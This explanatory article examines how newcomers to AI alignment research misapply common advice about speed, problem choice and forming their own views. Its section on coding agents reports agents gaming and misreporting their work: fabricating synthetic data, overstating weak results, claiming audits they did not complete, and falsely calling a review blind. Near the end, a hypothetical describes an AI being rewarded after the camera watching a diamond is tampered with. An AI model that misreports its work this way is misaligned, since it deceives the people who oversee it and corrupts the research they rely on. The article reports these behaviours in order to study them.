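# Common ways newcomers misapply alignment research advice

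## What advice do new alignment researchers get, and what counts as misapplying it?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people who oversee them. In empirical work, they run experiments on existing models, for example to find out which computations inside a language model lead to a given answer. In conceptual work, they reason about what the problem is and what a solution must do, which includes asking what it means for a machine to have a goal.

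New alignment researchers get much of their guidance as short rules from people already in the field. Common ones are "go fast", "work on the hardest problem" and "think for yourself". Mentors and newcomers both report that these rules can do harm. When newcomers apply them in situations their authors did not have in mind, they produce shallow results, can't get started, or repeat work that others did years ago.

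### Why the field runs on rules of thumb

Alignment has no stock of long-proven methods to teach newcomers, as chemistry does, because nobody has yet solved the problem for systems more capable than their overseers. Researchers also disagree about how far away a solution is. *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) guesses that the work is perhaps 10 to 20 per cent done. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, thinks the task is probably harder than anything humanity has ever done. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people.) Benson-Tilsen calls the field pre-paradigm, meaning that nobody is close to knowing even how to look for a solution, and tells newcomers that there is no such thing as typical alignment research, since the few people who do it work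 in quite different ways.

Empirical work is only slightly more settled. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Neel Nanda (2025) writes about mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, after supervising more than twenty papers. Nanda says that even in this field it is far from settled when to continue with a direction and when to drop it. Researchers learn to make these decisions by making them, predicting how they will turn out, and seeing where they were wrong. A mentor speeds this up by telling beginners which decisions were good. Few beginners have a mentor to ask every day, so they take away rules from the conversations they do have.

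### Who gives the advice

Much of the advice new alignment researchers get comes from posts on a handful of web forums. Some posts are by established researchers. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety career advice*, for example, collects what he most often tells people who ask. Others are by people new to the field. A former data scientist wrote *(My suggestions) On Beginner Steps in AI Alignment* (2022) after spending about 75 hours on the subject. It describes beginners going back and forth between forum posts, one-to-one advice calls and their own thinking.

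Training programmes are the other source of advice. MATS, which according to its *Frequently asked questions* now stands for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for several months. By MATS's count, it has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021, with more than 100 mentors from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from smaller research groups. The winter 2027 programme takes twelve weeks at forty hours a week, in Berkeley and London, and some fellows can stay for another six or twelve months. Fellows work out a research direction with their mentor and become more independent over time. Several other fellowships are similar. *If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk* reports that its author has had one-to-one conversations with roughly 75 fellows from five of them, mostly in AI governance, and that some of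 those conversations drift towards the largest questions, such as how hard alignment is.

### What the three rules ask for

The advice to "go fast" is about learning quickly. In *My research process*, Nanda (2025) advises researchers to shorten the feedback loop, the time from having an idea for an experiment to seeing its result. Nanda also advises them to choose experiments by how much they will learn per hour, and to find out as early as possible if a direction is doomed. Nanda says explicitly that going fast is not just about working long hours or cutting corners.

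In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022), John Wentworth bluntly advocates the rule about the hardest problem. He wants researchers to identify the obstacles that proposals repeatedly hit and nobody knows how to remove, then work on those directly instead of designing around them. He calls them Hamming problems, after the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask colleagues what the important problems in their field were and why they were working on something else. Benson-Tilsen gives similar advice but warns that such work attracts less funding, fewer mentors and fewer collaborators, and says it is fine to decline it for those reasons.

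The advice to "think for yourself" usually means that newcomers should form an inside view, a belief they hold because they can follow the argument for it. The alternative is deference, adopting a conclusion because someone they trust holds it. In a reply to Nanda's *Concrete Advice for Forming Inside Views on AI Safety* (2022), alignment researcher Rohin Shah says the purpose of forming inside views is to do better research rather than to reach truer opinions, since nobody can go beyond what others know without a detailed picture of their own. Benson-Tilsen wants newcomers to study what others have learned but defer as little as possible, especially on the background questions that decide what they will spend years on.

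### Misapplied advice, bad advice and bad execution

People misapply advice when they follow it without meeting the conditions that make it sound. In an example from Shah's reply, Alice, an expert, has a detailed picture of how AI could go wrong and which solutions might help. Bob, a newcomer who trusts Alice, asks what to work on, and Alice has to reduce that picture to a short phrase, "robustness of neural networks", which roughly means their ability to keep behaving well on unfamiliar inputs. This is good advice for someone who shares Alice's picture or has Alice as a mentor. Bob has neither and starts a project right away. Shah expects the project to improve a different kind of robustness from the one Alice meant, and so to be useless for alignment. Using illustrative numbers, Shah gives Bob perhaps a 1% chance of valuable progress on robustness, compared with 50% on a topic Bob has reasoned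 through personally. Bob should choose the second topic, even though Alice is more likely to be right about which topic matters more.

Bad advice, by contrast, fails almost regardless of who follows it. Nanda's example is telling researchers to just try harder to be sceptical of their own results, which does little in practice. Good advice can also fail when someone carries it out badly. For example, a researcher who is right to move fast may write such careless code that fixing the bugs takes up the time saved. Unlike Bob, who needs different advice, this researcher needs to write cleaner code.

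Real cases are often less clear, because a three-word rule omits its conditions and the listener has to supply them. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022), Nanda recalls taking the message about inside views to mean that he had to settle, alone and before graduating, whether AI safety was a real problem and which research direction was best. He nearly gave up on the field. This could count as misapplying the advice or as mishearing it. Nanda attributes it to his own interpretation, though nothing in the rule as he heard it would have corrected him.

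### The seven traps

Akash (2022), in *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into*, a forum post written with Thomas Larsen, lists mistakes that the two often saw in new researchers and sometimes in experienced ones. The post also opens Orpheus16's *Leveling Up* (2023), a reading list that Akash compiled under that name for people with up to about two years of experience. It is an impression, as the "we think" in the title admits, and comes with no count of the people behind it. These are the traps Akash and Larsen describe:

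1. New researchers think they must catch up on the literature before they can contribute ideas. Akash and Larsen would have them write down naive hypotheses early, because other people's ways of framing the problem are hard to ignore once absorbed.
2. They pursue proxy goals. Typically they spend three months or more on something like learning machine learning, without a theory of change (an account of how the work would end up reducing the danger from AI). They then cannot tell which skills matter or when to stop.
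3. When they fail to understand something, they conclude that they are stupid. But the text may be unclear or wrong, or its author may not understand the matter either. The suggested check is to ask for an explanation fit for an intelligent high-school student, and to grow suspicious of ideas that keep failing it.
4. They rarely challenge the framings of authority figures. Many hear that the problem divides into outer alignment (giving a system the right objective) and inner alignment (getting the trained system to actually pursue it). They set to work on one half without noticing that the division is itself only a model.
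5. They do not distinguish intuitions from hypotheses. Two people who disagree about whether evolution is a useful analogy for AI training say that they have different intuitions and move on, when they could have asked where each intuition comes from and what would test it.
6. They join a senior researcher's agenda, a connected programme of work resting on one view of the problem, without understanding how it would help solve alignment as a whole. The post's examples are Circuits, which takes neural networks apart into small working pieces, and infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent can reason about a world too complex for it to model exactly. The remedy is to attempt the entire problem, alone or with friends, by proposing full solutions, breaking them and patching them.
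7. They spend too long on the underlying mathematics and computer science, or on degrees in them. Linear algebra, the differentiation part of multivariable calculus, probability theory and basic machine learning deserve proper study. The rest can wait until the work calls for it.

The list gives conflicting advice when its seven items are followed as separate instructions. Traps 1 and 7 are both about too much preparation, and a reader trying to avoid them may never learn the mathematics that a problem requires. Akash and Larsen themselves give this example of going too far. Such a reader may also miss what earlier researchers worked out. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is already a problem in the field, because the few who study the important questions share what they have learned but others do not build on it.

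Akash and Larsen qualify their advice on trap 2 by warning that anyone who demands a complete story of impact before doing anything may end up doing nothing. The warning matters especially for empirical work because, as Nanda describes it, research includes an exploration stage in which people do not yet know the right question and should run experiments anyway.

The advice for traps 3 and 4 is to doubt authorities more, and Benson-Tilsen has seen people take it too far. They question whichever assumption is easiest to question ("alignment to what?") and so avoid hearing the lesson that someone experienced is trying to give them.

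Trap 6 conflicts with common advice. Nanda recommends leaning on a mentor for the first project or two, and taking a problem from the mentor is a normal way to begin. His 2022 account of forming views includes a small calculation in favour of joining someone's agenda. Suppose ten good researchers hold different views and only one is right. A newcomer who gives each view 10% credence has sensible beliefs but no direction. One who picks a researcher at random and fully adopts that person's agenda will get much more research done, and Nanda reckons this is the better bet in expectation, even though nine picks out of ten are wrong. Shah warns about Bob but allows that Bob might do the most good by carrying out Alice's agenda with Alice as mentor. So a borrowed agenda is a trap mainly for people who don't know the reasons behind it and have nobody nearby to explain them.

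Akash and Larsen end by asking readers to consider "the law of equal and opposite advice", the idea that for almost any piece of advice, some people need to hear the opposite. They say that each of the seven traps has an opposite trap, but they do not discuss how readers might tell which of the two they are more likely to fall into.

### Objections to the list

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, commented the day after the post appeared that many alignment experts seem to assume every newcomer is in their early twenties and has no other expertise. Miller thought people who arrive from a successful career are much less likely to fall into traps 3 to 6, but have their own trap of believing that alignment research would progress much faster if only these "kids" understood the newcomer's old field. He admitted to sometimes thinking so himself. In a comment on the data scientist's beginner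 guide, he added that psychologists, economists and moral philosophers probably each start with their own distinctive bad ideas about alignment and have things to unlearn first. The guide's author was not sure that much of the advice changes for experienced people. It surely does for traps 3 and 4, since a professor who already thinks the young researchers are confused does not need encouragement to doubt them.

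Another commenter, Guy Raveh, asked how anyone could know that avoiding proxy goals and degrees leads to a productive field, and not just to more people who resemble researchers already considered successful. Raveh pointed out that many people who have made important contributions hold PhDs, though this is weak evidence by itself, since they might have done good work anyway. His stronger point is that nobody is close to solving alignment, so nobody knows how valuable it is to be able to engage with current research without a much broader education. The same problem affects advice beyond this list, because a mentor can see whether a newcomer is becoming more like the researchers the mentor admires, but has no solution to alignment to check those researchers' work against.

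Part of the disagreement is about time. Akash and Larsen claim that a newcomer can get near the frontier of alignment knowledge in six months to a year, whereas full courses of study take several years. They offer no evidence for the figure, and one reader, Alex HT, asked how people were supposed to do it. Another commenter under *7 traps* argued that if AGI is two or three years away, two years of preparation would use up most of the remaining time. On that view, long study is a mistake for nearly everybody, but someone who expects AGI to take decades could read the same warning about degrees and reasonably enrol.

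## How does "go fast" lead to shallow results?

Nanda advises researchers to "go fast" because they usually start a project confused and become less confused by running experiments. Each experiment depends on what the last one showed, so they can't be run in parallel, and progress depends on how long each round takes. This would be true even if there were plenty of time before AGI. But a newcomer who expects AGI within a few years has a separate reason to hurry, and may think the advice is about short timelines.

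In practice, a researcher who goes fast tries code on the smallest model that will run it, trains on a little data to see whether there is any effect, and checks every hour or two whether they are still learning anything. Nanda suggests that beginners in interpretability make a new plot every few minutes when experiments are short enough, and change their approach after two hours without learning anything. To find out early whether a direction will fail, the researcher identifies the assumption it most depends on, then runs the quickest, roughest experiment that could disprove that assumption.

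Ethan Perez (2024), an Anthropic researcher, gives speed even more weight. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* lists what Perez looks for in collaborators on language model experiments, excluding interpretability work, and roughly how much each quality counts. Getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70 per cent, including 45 for speed of implementation. Setting the direction counts for 20, clear communication for 5 and everything else for 5. A collaborator who is doing really well discusses an idea one day and reports whether it worked the next.

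Nothing on the list involves questioning a result. This is less risky than it looks, because Perez chooses the problem for first-time researchers, asks for an update after every full day of work, and goes through plots and tables with them each week, partly to notice what they have missed. A newcomer working alone can copy the 70 per cent but has nobody to notice what they missed in the plots.

People also hear the advice before they have done any research. MAIA, a student AI alignment group at MIT, expects participants in its course to be able to prioritise for information gain and design fast experimental loops by the end of week eight. The course objectives also cover the stages of an empirical project, and speed is much more useful in some of those stages than in others.

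### Going fast is partly about order

Perez and MAIA both refer readers to *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, a 2018 essay by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Steinhardt had made little progress for over a year, then changed his approach and finished a project every four months on average, though he says other changes helped too. He used to do the easy parts of a project first. He would then reach the hard part, hit an obstacle that made the whole plan unworkable, and have to throw away the easy parts.

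The order of a project's steps can matter, as an example with illustrative numbers shows. Suppose a project has two steps that must both succeed, and the researcher learns whether a step has failed only at the end of it. Checking that a model shows the behaviour of interest takes one day and fails half the time. Building a proper dataset takes five days and fails one time in ten.

- With the check first, the researcher always spends one day and goes on to the five-day step only half the time: 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 expected days.
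- With the dataset first, the researcher always spends five days and nine times in ten spends one more: 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9 expected days.

The project has the same 45% chance of success either way, but the researcher in the first case saves 2.4 days on average without typing faster, working later or skipping a control.

Steinhardt's general rule is to start with the step that gives the most information per unit of time, and he offers two ways to measure that. One is to count the expected time saved, as above. The other is to assume that failure can show up at any moment during a step. A step that takes time T and succeeds with probability p then has a failure rate of ln(1/p)/T, and the researcher does the steps with the highest rates first. In the example, the rates are about 0.69 per day for the check and 0.02 for the dataset, so both methods put the check first.

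Ranking tasks by expected time saved and ranking them by failure rate can give different orders. Steinhardt compares a 30-minute task that succeeds 90% of the time with a four-hour task that succeeds 40% of the time. Counting time saved, the short task should go first, because it saves 24 minutes in expectation against 18 for the long one. By failure rate, the long task narrowly wins, because a four-hour task that is going to fail will often show signs of it well before the four hours are up. Steinhardt thinks the assumptions behind both methods are somewhat wrong in practice, and that nobody can estimate such probabilities well anyway. The habit of asking which part of the plan is most likely to make it fail, and whether there is a quick way to find out, is still useful. For instance, before setting up a large dataset, a researcher can download a few thousand examples and read some of them.

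Quick failures can mislead as well. A failed experiment doesn't show that the approach can't work, because, as Steinhardt points out, the researcher may have tried only a tenth of a per cent of the ways to carry it out. Steinhardt wants an argument for why the approach is doomed before dropping it for good. Someone who tries five ideas in a week and gives each up after one bad result may have learned very little about any of them.

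### What each stage asks for

*How I Think About My Research Process* divides research into four stages and gives each of the last three a "north star", the one aim that should determine what to do next.

Ideation is choosing a problem. A beginner with no mentor to supply one can start by repeating and extending an existing paper.

Exploration comes next, and its aim is to gain information. The researcher may have no hypothesis, only a question such as what changes inside a language model when developers train it to chat. Speed matters most here. It is fine to look closely at a single prompt. It is also fine to believe something false for a few days, as long as the researcher keeps running experiments that could expose the mistake. In Nanda's experience, working out what is going on and planning what to do often takes more than half of a project.

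The understanding stage begins once a researcher has a hypothesis specific enough to write down and some idea of what evidence would count for or against it. Nanda's example is the hypothesis that chat models store a summary of the user's prompt in the marker that closes the user's turn. Researchers now aim to convince themselves that the hypothesis is true or false, and scepticism replaces speed as the priority.

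In distillation, the researcher turns the findings into a few claims and argues for them to other people. The standard of evidence rises again, because readers are more sceptical than the researcher and have not seen the months of work behind the claims.

The same result can be good work in one stage and inadequate in the next. Suppose, to extend Nanda's example, that someone trains a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity) and finds that it can predict the topic of the prompt from the activity at the closing marker. That is a good result for an afternoon of exploration. Before believing the hypothesis, the researcher should at least try the same probe on the last ordinary word before the marker. If the probe does equally well there, the marker isn't special. To publish, the researcher also has to explain how they selected the prompts and show that randomly chosen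 ones behave the same way.

Nanda reports that junior researchers often get stuck early because they think they are in the understanding stage when they are still exploring. They feel bad about not having a hypothesis or an obvious next step. "Go fast" is good advice for them. Other people make the reverse mistake and produce shallow results. After they have explored for a few weeks, something works, and they write it up as though they had tested it.

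The stages aren't strictly separate, and Nanda expects people to return to exploration whenever a result looks odd. They often do so because of problems they notice while writing. He advises the people he supervises to start the write-up a month before a conference deadline, because writing helps them notice holes and missing experiments. Perez similarly allows two to four weeks or more for writing a paper, because even authors who have their main results discover that they need more experiments to understand what is going on. Newcomers who see writing as time taken from research, and leave two days for it, also miss out on those experiments.

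### When exploratory evidence goes into a paper

The value of a quick test depends on what share of hunches are true to begin with. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% are true, and that a quick test passes 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 hunches, 180 of the 200 true ones pass, and so do 240 of the 800 false ones. Only 43% of the 420 hunches that pass are true.

The chance that the hunch is true has doubled to 43%, so for someone who is exploring, following it up is probably the best use of the next day. But a claim published on that basis would be more likely to be false than true. Adding a control, independent of the first test, that passes 90% of the true hunches and 10% of the false ones would leave 162 true hunches and 24 false ones, so a hunch that passes both is true 87% of the time. The control takes extra time and rejects 18 true hunches that passed the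 first test.

The table varies the example in two ways that come up in practice.

| Situation | True, after passing the quick test | True, after also passing the control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hunch, 20% true beforehand | 43% | 87% |
| Surprising hunch, 5% true beforehand | 14% | 59% |
| Ordinary hunch, three tries at the quick test, best one kept | 28% | 77% |

The second row illustrates one reading of Nanda's warning that an exciting result is more likely to be false than a dull one. Most true results are dull, but a fair number of false ones are exciting, so the control matters most for the findings a newcomer is most eager to post the same evening. The third row assumes that the three tries are independent and that a single pass counts as success. This roughly describes someone who keeps adjusting an experiment until it works and then reports the version that worked. Nanda calls this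 grasping at straws for a positive result, and says he thinks well of people who release a careful negative result instead.

The calculation holds only if the control is independent of the first test. If a bug in the code made the first test pass, and the control runs on the same code, the control will probably pass too, and the 87% will be unjustified. Such bugs can be hard to notice. Nanda's example is that open models use different conversation formats, and the wrong format may make a model only slightly worse, which corrupts the results without causing a crash.

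The symptom Nanda mentions most is failing to test "boring" explanations. He often dismisses a paper because he can see a simple explanation for the results that its authors never tested. He says novices tend to overlook hypotheses like "this component in the first layer matters for every input, and there is nothing special about my prompt". More experienced people do it too. He gives the example of RMU, a published method for making models forget dangerous knowledge, which was said to work by finding a meaningful direction in the model's internal activity. Swapping in a random direction is a quick experiment, and by his account, later work found that it did just as well because what mattered was adding something large enough to break the model.

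Cherry-picking is the easiest mistake to carry over from exploration, because explorers should be picking out striking cases. Nanda recommends keeping a document of these highlights, but they become a problem when researchers use them as the evidence section of a write-up. He recommends including randomly selected examples in any write-up that relies on individual cases, unless the claim is only that something happens at least once, which a single good example proves.

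Nanda estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors were not sceptical enough. He doesn't explain how he arrived at this figure, though he has seen a lot of beginners' work. He had mentored 50 junior researchers over three years, according to *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that speed is the cause. He doesn't separate hurried papers from slow ones, or newcomers' papers from professors', and a researcher can spend two years on a favourite idea without testing a more mundane explanation.

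Fast researchers may also be better at checking their results. Someone who can run an experiment in ten minutes can run the control just as quickly, so they are less tempted to skip it than someone whose experiments take a week. If so, speed does no harm by itself, and results are shallow when people use the time they saved to start something new instead of checking. This fits what Nanda recommends, though nobody seems to have measured it.

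### Reading for months before the first experiment

Advice to go fast is aimed at people who move too slowly. Nanda describes a common mistake "among academic types", who spend months reading every paper they can find before they write any code. He advises beginners in interpretability to stop after a month at most and learn the rest while doing research, on a schedule of small projects described in a later section. He argues that running experiments teaches people which papers matter and why, and that many papers are misleading or wrong, which is hard to notice for someone who has never run an experiment.

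Perez goes further and calls reading papers "generally not very important" compared with running one's own experiments. He makes exceptions for the start of a project, when people need to know what others have done, and for a closely related paper that appears midway. He also makes an exception for areas such as adversarial robustness (keeping a model reliable when someone is trying to fool it), where much of the earlier work is relevant. People who forget these exceptions may well repeat somebody else's work.

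Reading is the most respectable way to put off an experiment, but some people do it by searching for the perfect project or the best possible next step. Nanda, who trained as a pure mathematician, says he struggled with this himself and missed working with things he could prove. He had to accept that research offers no correct next step, only a best guess to act on and then revise. He thinks the stakes are low for beginners, since most of the value of an early project is what they learn from it, and they learn from bad decisions too.

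He raises the objection that people might move too fast, and partly accepts it because haste causes bugs. He calls this a hard balance and mostly recommends trying things and seeing how they go. He adds that many ways of speeding up, such as choosing better experiments, don't have this trade-off. He also says people should keep time for reflection instead of feeling pressure to produce results constantly.

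That addresses the worry about wasted time, but not the worry that a fast researcher will publish something false. Nanda covers the second separately, under truth-seeking. Someone who hears only "move fast" misses this advice, which makes shallow work more likely.

### What coding agents change

By early 2026, AI agents that write and run code had made quick first tests very easy to run. Willison (2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher who used to explore a new idea by building something rough or asking a student to run something short. He now gives the question to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and gets a first answer with almost no human effort. He is describing exploration, or finding out whether a question is worth pursuing, and says he doesn't know how this will affect research in the long run.

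Using agents to test ideas quickly is likely to leave people with many false results to identify. At the rates given earlier, an agent that puts 1,000 hunches through the quick test hands back 420 that passed, of which 240 are false. *You and Your Research Agent*, an account by the interpretability company Goodfire of several months of working with agents in 2025, reports that people's time for checking results had become the main bottleneck.

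Goodfire also found its agents biased towards optimism. Some agents generated synthetic data when a bug blocked the real result, or drew the trend they expected to find in a dataset they could not download. Agents also described a mediocre score as "meaningful signal", played up the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result, and accepted 100% accuracy that was caused by an error. Mentors warn beginners about most of these mistakes. When a beginner gives the experiments to an agent, therefore, neither may question a promising result.

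The company calls the backlog of unreviewed results "shallow" debt because people can continue working on related questions without having checked them, whereas they may lose the ability to change a large piece of software they haven't read. The label seems right until someone puts one of the results in a paper or uses it to choose the next month's work.

*MATS 9 retrospective and advice* is a newcomer's account of being a MATS fellow from January to March 2026. The fellow had never used a GPU (the kind of chip that runs these experiments) before, and felt steadily encouraged by two mentors to be faster and more ambitious. Some of the resulting changes sped up the work without making the experiments less careful. The fellow first learned to leave experiments running overnight, then realised that 32 GPUs for half an hour do as much computing as two GPUs for eight hours, and started getting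 answers sixteen times sooner.

The fellow tried supervising four substantial experiments at once, each carried out by Claude. All four had critical logical flaws, because nobody could keep that many in mind well enough to check them. Supervising two at a time worked, sometimes with a third or fourth agent on small jobs such as plotting. This is one person's experience, but it gives a rough idea of when going faster started to do more harm than good.

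The same account describes errors that the checking had to catch. Claude would explain away failed cases as noise, or report that it had audited a dataset after looking at less than a tenth of it. When asked to have other agents review data "blind", without knowing which behaviour to look for, it frequently named the behaviour in the file name and then reported that the review had been blind. A person who read only the report would have counted this as an independent control.

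These observations concern particular models. The fellow was using Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and expected the details to go out of date very quickly. Goodfire expected many of the bad habits to disappear as models improved. Better agents would rule out more false hunches before a person sees them, but they would also produce more results to judge, so it is hard to say whether people will properly check a larger or smaller share.

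The longest trial of fast research with little supervision comes from outside alignment. *More on vibe researching* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Gans spent a year on the question "can we do research at high speed without much human input". He produced many working papers, published a handful, and judged the experiment a failure. He still intends to use AI first, but with deliberate pauses and more feedback from colleagues at seminars.

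Advisers disagree about how much of the code newcomers should read. BlueDot's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* tells people on a 30-hour research project to let AI write all of it. It argues that 30 hours is too short to learn both engineering and research, so they should spend the time on research taste, the trained judgement of which questions and ideas are worth pursuing. It also tells them to check the code by asking the same model for a summary and questioning it until they are confident the code does what they intended.

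The first part of this is reasonable, since more rounds of experiment in 30 hours mean more practice at choosing them. The check is weak because a model that got the experiment wrong when writing the code may well repeat the mistake when explaining it. Goodfire had some success using a different model as critic, with GPT-5 finding an error in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. BlueDot also urges people to write up and share what they find, and at that point exploratory standards are no longer enough.

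Nanda is as keen on AI coding tools as BlueDot is, and thinks much of the improvement he saw in his MATS fellows over six months came from better models. But if AI wrote most of the code for a key experiment, he recommends rewriting that code by hand before publishing, in case it contains a bug. Applicants to his MATS stream may use whatever tools they like, but he holds them responsible for the quality of the code and rejects write-ups that read like "LLM slop".

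## Why does "work on the hardest problem" leave some newcomers unable to start?

Going fast only helps people who already have a problem to work on. Newcomers have to choose one first, and many hear that it should be the most important or the hardest in the field. Alignment writers often support this advice by citing the mathematician Richard Hamming, who spent thirty years at Bell Laboratories. In his talk *You and Your Research*, Hamming (1986) asked why so few scientists make significant contributions.

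Hamming asked the chemists at Bell Labs about important problems over lunch. Eventually he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work was unimportant and unlikely to lead to anything important, and after that he had to find another table. One of the chemists, Dave McCall, thought about the question all summer and told Hamming that this had been worthwhile, although he hadn't changed his research. McCall became head of the department a couple of months later, and Hamming never heard of the others again. The story is weak support for switching problems, because McCall did well without switching.

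### A reasonable attack

Hamming then cautioned that a problem's importance depends on whether "you have a reasonable attack". While he was at Bell Labs, nobody there worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, though success at any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize and any sum of money. He didn't consider them important problems because nobody knew how to begin.

Hamming did want people to keep the big problems in mind. He said most great scientists know 10 to 20 important problems that they can't yet attack, and work on other things until a new idea bears on one of them. Then they drop everything else and pursue it. He kept Friday afternoons, 10 per cent of his time by his estimate, for large questions such as how computers would change science.

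Hamming also described scientists who, after a famous success, feel that only great problems are worthy of them. They stop working on small problems, the "little acorns" that grow into oaks, and produce much less. He thought this had happened to Claude Shannon after information theory. A newcomer who will accept only the hardest problem in alignment makes the same mistake without having had such a success.

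Alignment writers don't always pass on the condition. *Research Hamming Questions*, a forum post that adapts Hamming's lunch-table questions for alignment researchers, closes with the original questions and his remark that people who don't work on important problems are unlikely to do important work. In the talk, his warning about what counts as important begins three sentences after that remark.

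Wentworth's 2022 project principles nearly reverse Hamming's condition. If a problem seems pretty solvable, he writes, it probably isn't one of the "Hard Parts" that researchers should tackle. If nobody knew how to attack a problem, Hamming would have kept it on his list and waited, but Wentworth wants people to start on it now. He argues that attempts to get around a Hard Part take several years and leave the field no closer to solving it. His examples are understanding agency in general and what goes on inside trained networks.

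The principles do include some advice on how to start. Wentworth tells researchers to begin with an intuitive story of what they expect to find, to make its vague concepts precise, and to study a network's internal structure as well as its behaviour. This may be enough for someone with the right training to start, but someone who remembers only "tackle the Hamming problems" has a topic and doesn't know what to do first.

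One commenter asked Wentworth what people should do if a hard part turns out to be impossible, and suggested trying to prove that it is. The commenter pointed out that in theoretical computer science, an impossibility proof often means only that the problem needs a different formulation. Hamming similarly observed that some scientists got an important result by studying why they couldn't solve a problem.

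### Does the hardest part have to come first?

*Focus on the Hardest Part First* gives a more careful argument for the rule. Suppose a research agenda succeeds only if someone solves problems A, B and C, and C looks nearly impossible. Years of work on A are wasted if C turns out to be unsolvable, and this risk is greatest when A is fun and gives quick feedback. The post objects to choosing A because C is frightening, but it allows work on A that would help with C or show whether C is feasible.

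A commenter cited Steinhardt's essay on ordering the steps of a project as a similar argument. But Steinhardt's rule ranks steps by how quickly they are likely to fail, so the hardest step doesn't always come first. For example, if C would take ten years and has a 1% chance of success, while A begins with a one-week check that succeeds half the time, the rule puts A's check first.

- C has a failure rate of ln(100)/10, or about 0.46 per year.
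- The check has a failure rate of ln(2) per week, or about 36 per year.

The check should go first, even though C is much more likely to make the plan fail. If somebody finds a quick test that could show C to be hopeless, that test should probably go first instead. So a person who wants to begin with the hardest part needs a quick way to learn about it, which is close to what Hamming meant by an attack.

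Another commenter would go straight for C only if there were reason to think the whole problem is solvable, if there were no way to get most of the value without C, and if it would take a lot of work to check whether the approaches to A and B succeed. The commenter thought these conditions almost never hold together. The post's author replied that in alignment there is normally no way to get most of the value without C, because a 90 per cent solution would still produce an AI that kills everyone. The commenter considered that an open question and expected partial solutions to be worth something. People who believe partial solutions are worthless have a much stronger reason to put C first, but they may still not know how to start on it.

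Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade on what the *Abstract advice* calls the hard problem, is unusually direct about the funding and collaborators people lose by working on it. Benson-Tilsen would rather hear newcomers say "I don't want to pay that really high price" than watch them take a loosely related job and persuade themselves that it addresses the hard part. Those who do try should keep a way out and avoid unnecessary sacrifices. Unlike the rule alone, this advice lets newcomers turn down the hardest problem without feeling like frauds.

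The same advice also makes starting harder because, according to Benson-Tilsen, no list of the real problems exists, and reading everything written about alignment wouldn't supply one. Benson-Tilsen suggests that newcomers start by proposing complete plans for a safe AGI and finding out how those plans fail, an exercise that a later section describes.

### Newcomers who never begin

Nanda wrote in 2025 that people trying to enter the field often get so absorbed in choosing the best option that they never start on any. He was answering a recent graduate who asked whether to spend hours, days or weeks choosing an agenda before learning the basics. The graduate worried that the choice would determine what to learn next, so a wrong one could waste a lot of time. Nanda suggested that a weekend on a small project would teach someone more about whether the work suits them than reading and thinking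 about it would.

One reader described having this habit. The reader would follow links until an article said to do something else, consider doing that, and then keep reading until other advice seemed more convincing. The reader got less done and learned less than they would have by simply trying something. Each article may have been sensible, but for someone in this state, another article explaining which problem matters most is another reason to wait.

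Garrett, Chu and Johannes, three MATS participants working with Wentworth, wrote *How (not) to choose a research project* (2022) after three weeks in the programme. They had spent the first week selecting a project, and the first day of that week on strategies for coming up with good ones. They wanted "True Names", mathematical definitions that fully capture an intuitive concept. They looked for a general method that would find the definition of any concept, rather than picking one concept to define. The method was meant to cover concepts such as roundness and whether a piece of cloth is in a pile, and they hoped it would eventually work for agency and optimisation too. Such a method would be very useful, but it is hard to see how anyone would find it before defining a few of the concepts.

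There are few direct reports of paralysis, and they don't show that the hardest-problem rule causes it. The three participants did choose a project, in a week set aside for choosing. Nanda's reader complained about conflicting advice in general. Nanda has described finding it hard to accept that research offers no provably correct next step, but that could also trouble someone working on an easy problem. In interviews, seven current and former MATS mentors noted that many participants get discouraged when they can't quickly find a promising direction. That is a related problem, but those participants had at least started looking.

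Anxiety about having to form one's own views, which the next section covers, can also stop people from starting. The two problems may be hard to tell apart in practice, because a newcomer who asks "what is the hardest problem?" will probably spend the month in much the same way as one who asks "which expert is right about the hardest problem?"

### Newcomers who switch to something easier

Other newcomers start on a hard problem, see no way forward, and drift to an easier one without deciding to. Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) describes this with an invented researcher, Carol, who is interested in eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, even when people can't check the report. Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and people judge its work by a camera feed. If someone tampers with the camera, the feed shows a diamond that is no longer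 there. The AI may know the diamond is gone, but the people training it would reward it because the diamond appears on the feed.

Carol notices that tampering of this kind removes the feedback she would normally use to improve her method. She wonders whether she could do without accurate sensors. Within seconds she sees that she has nowhere to begin and turns back to something easier. Wentworth calls this flinching away and says the justification comes afterwards. Carol might say that the problem is impossible without a simplifying assumption, that an easier version makes useful progress, or that near-term AIs will solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't consider the question at all, because people around her treat her work as useful.

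Wentworth adds a second explanation, which doesn't depend on people flinching from hard problems. In his example, Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AIs argue in front of a human judge, and has small but visible results. Funders can see Bob's results but can't easily tell whether they matter, so Bob stays. After this happens enough times, most people in the field are working on easy problems, even if nobody has deceived themselves.

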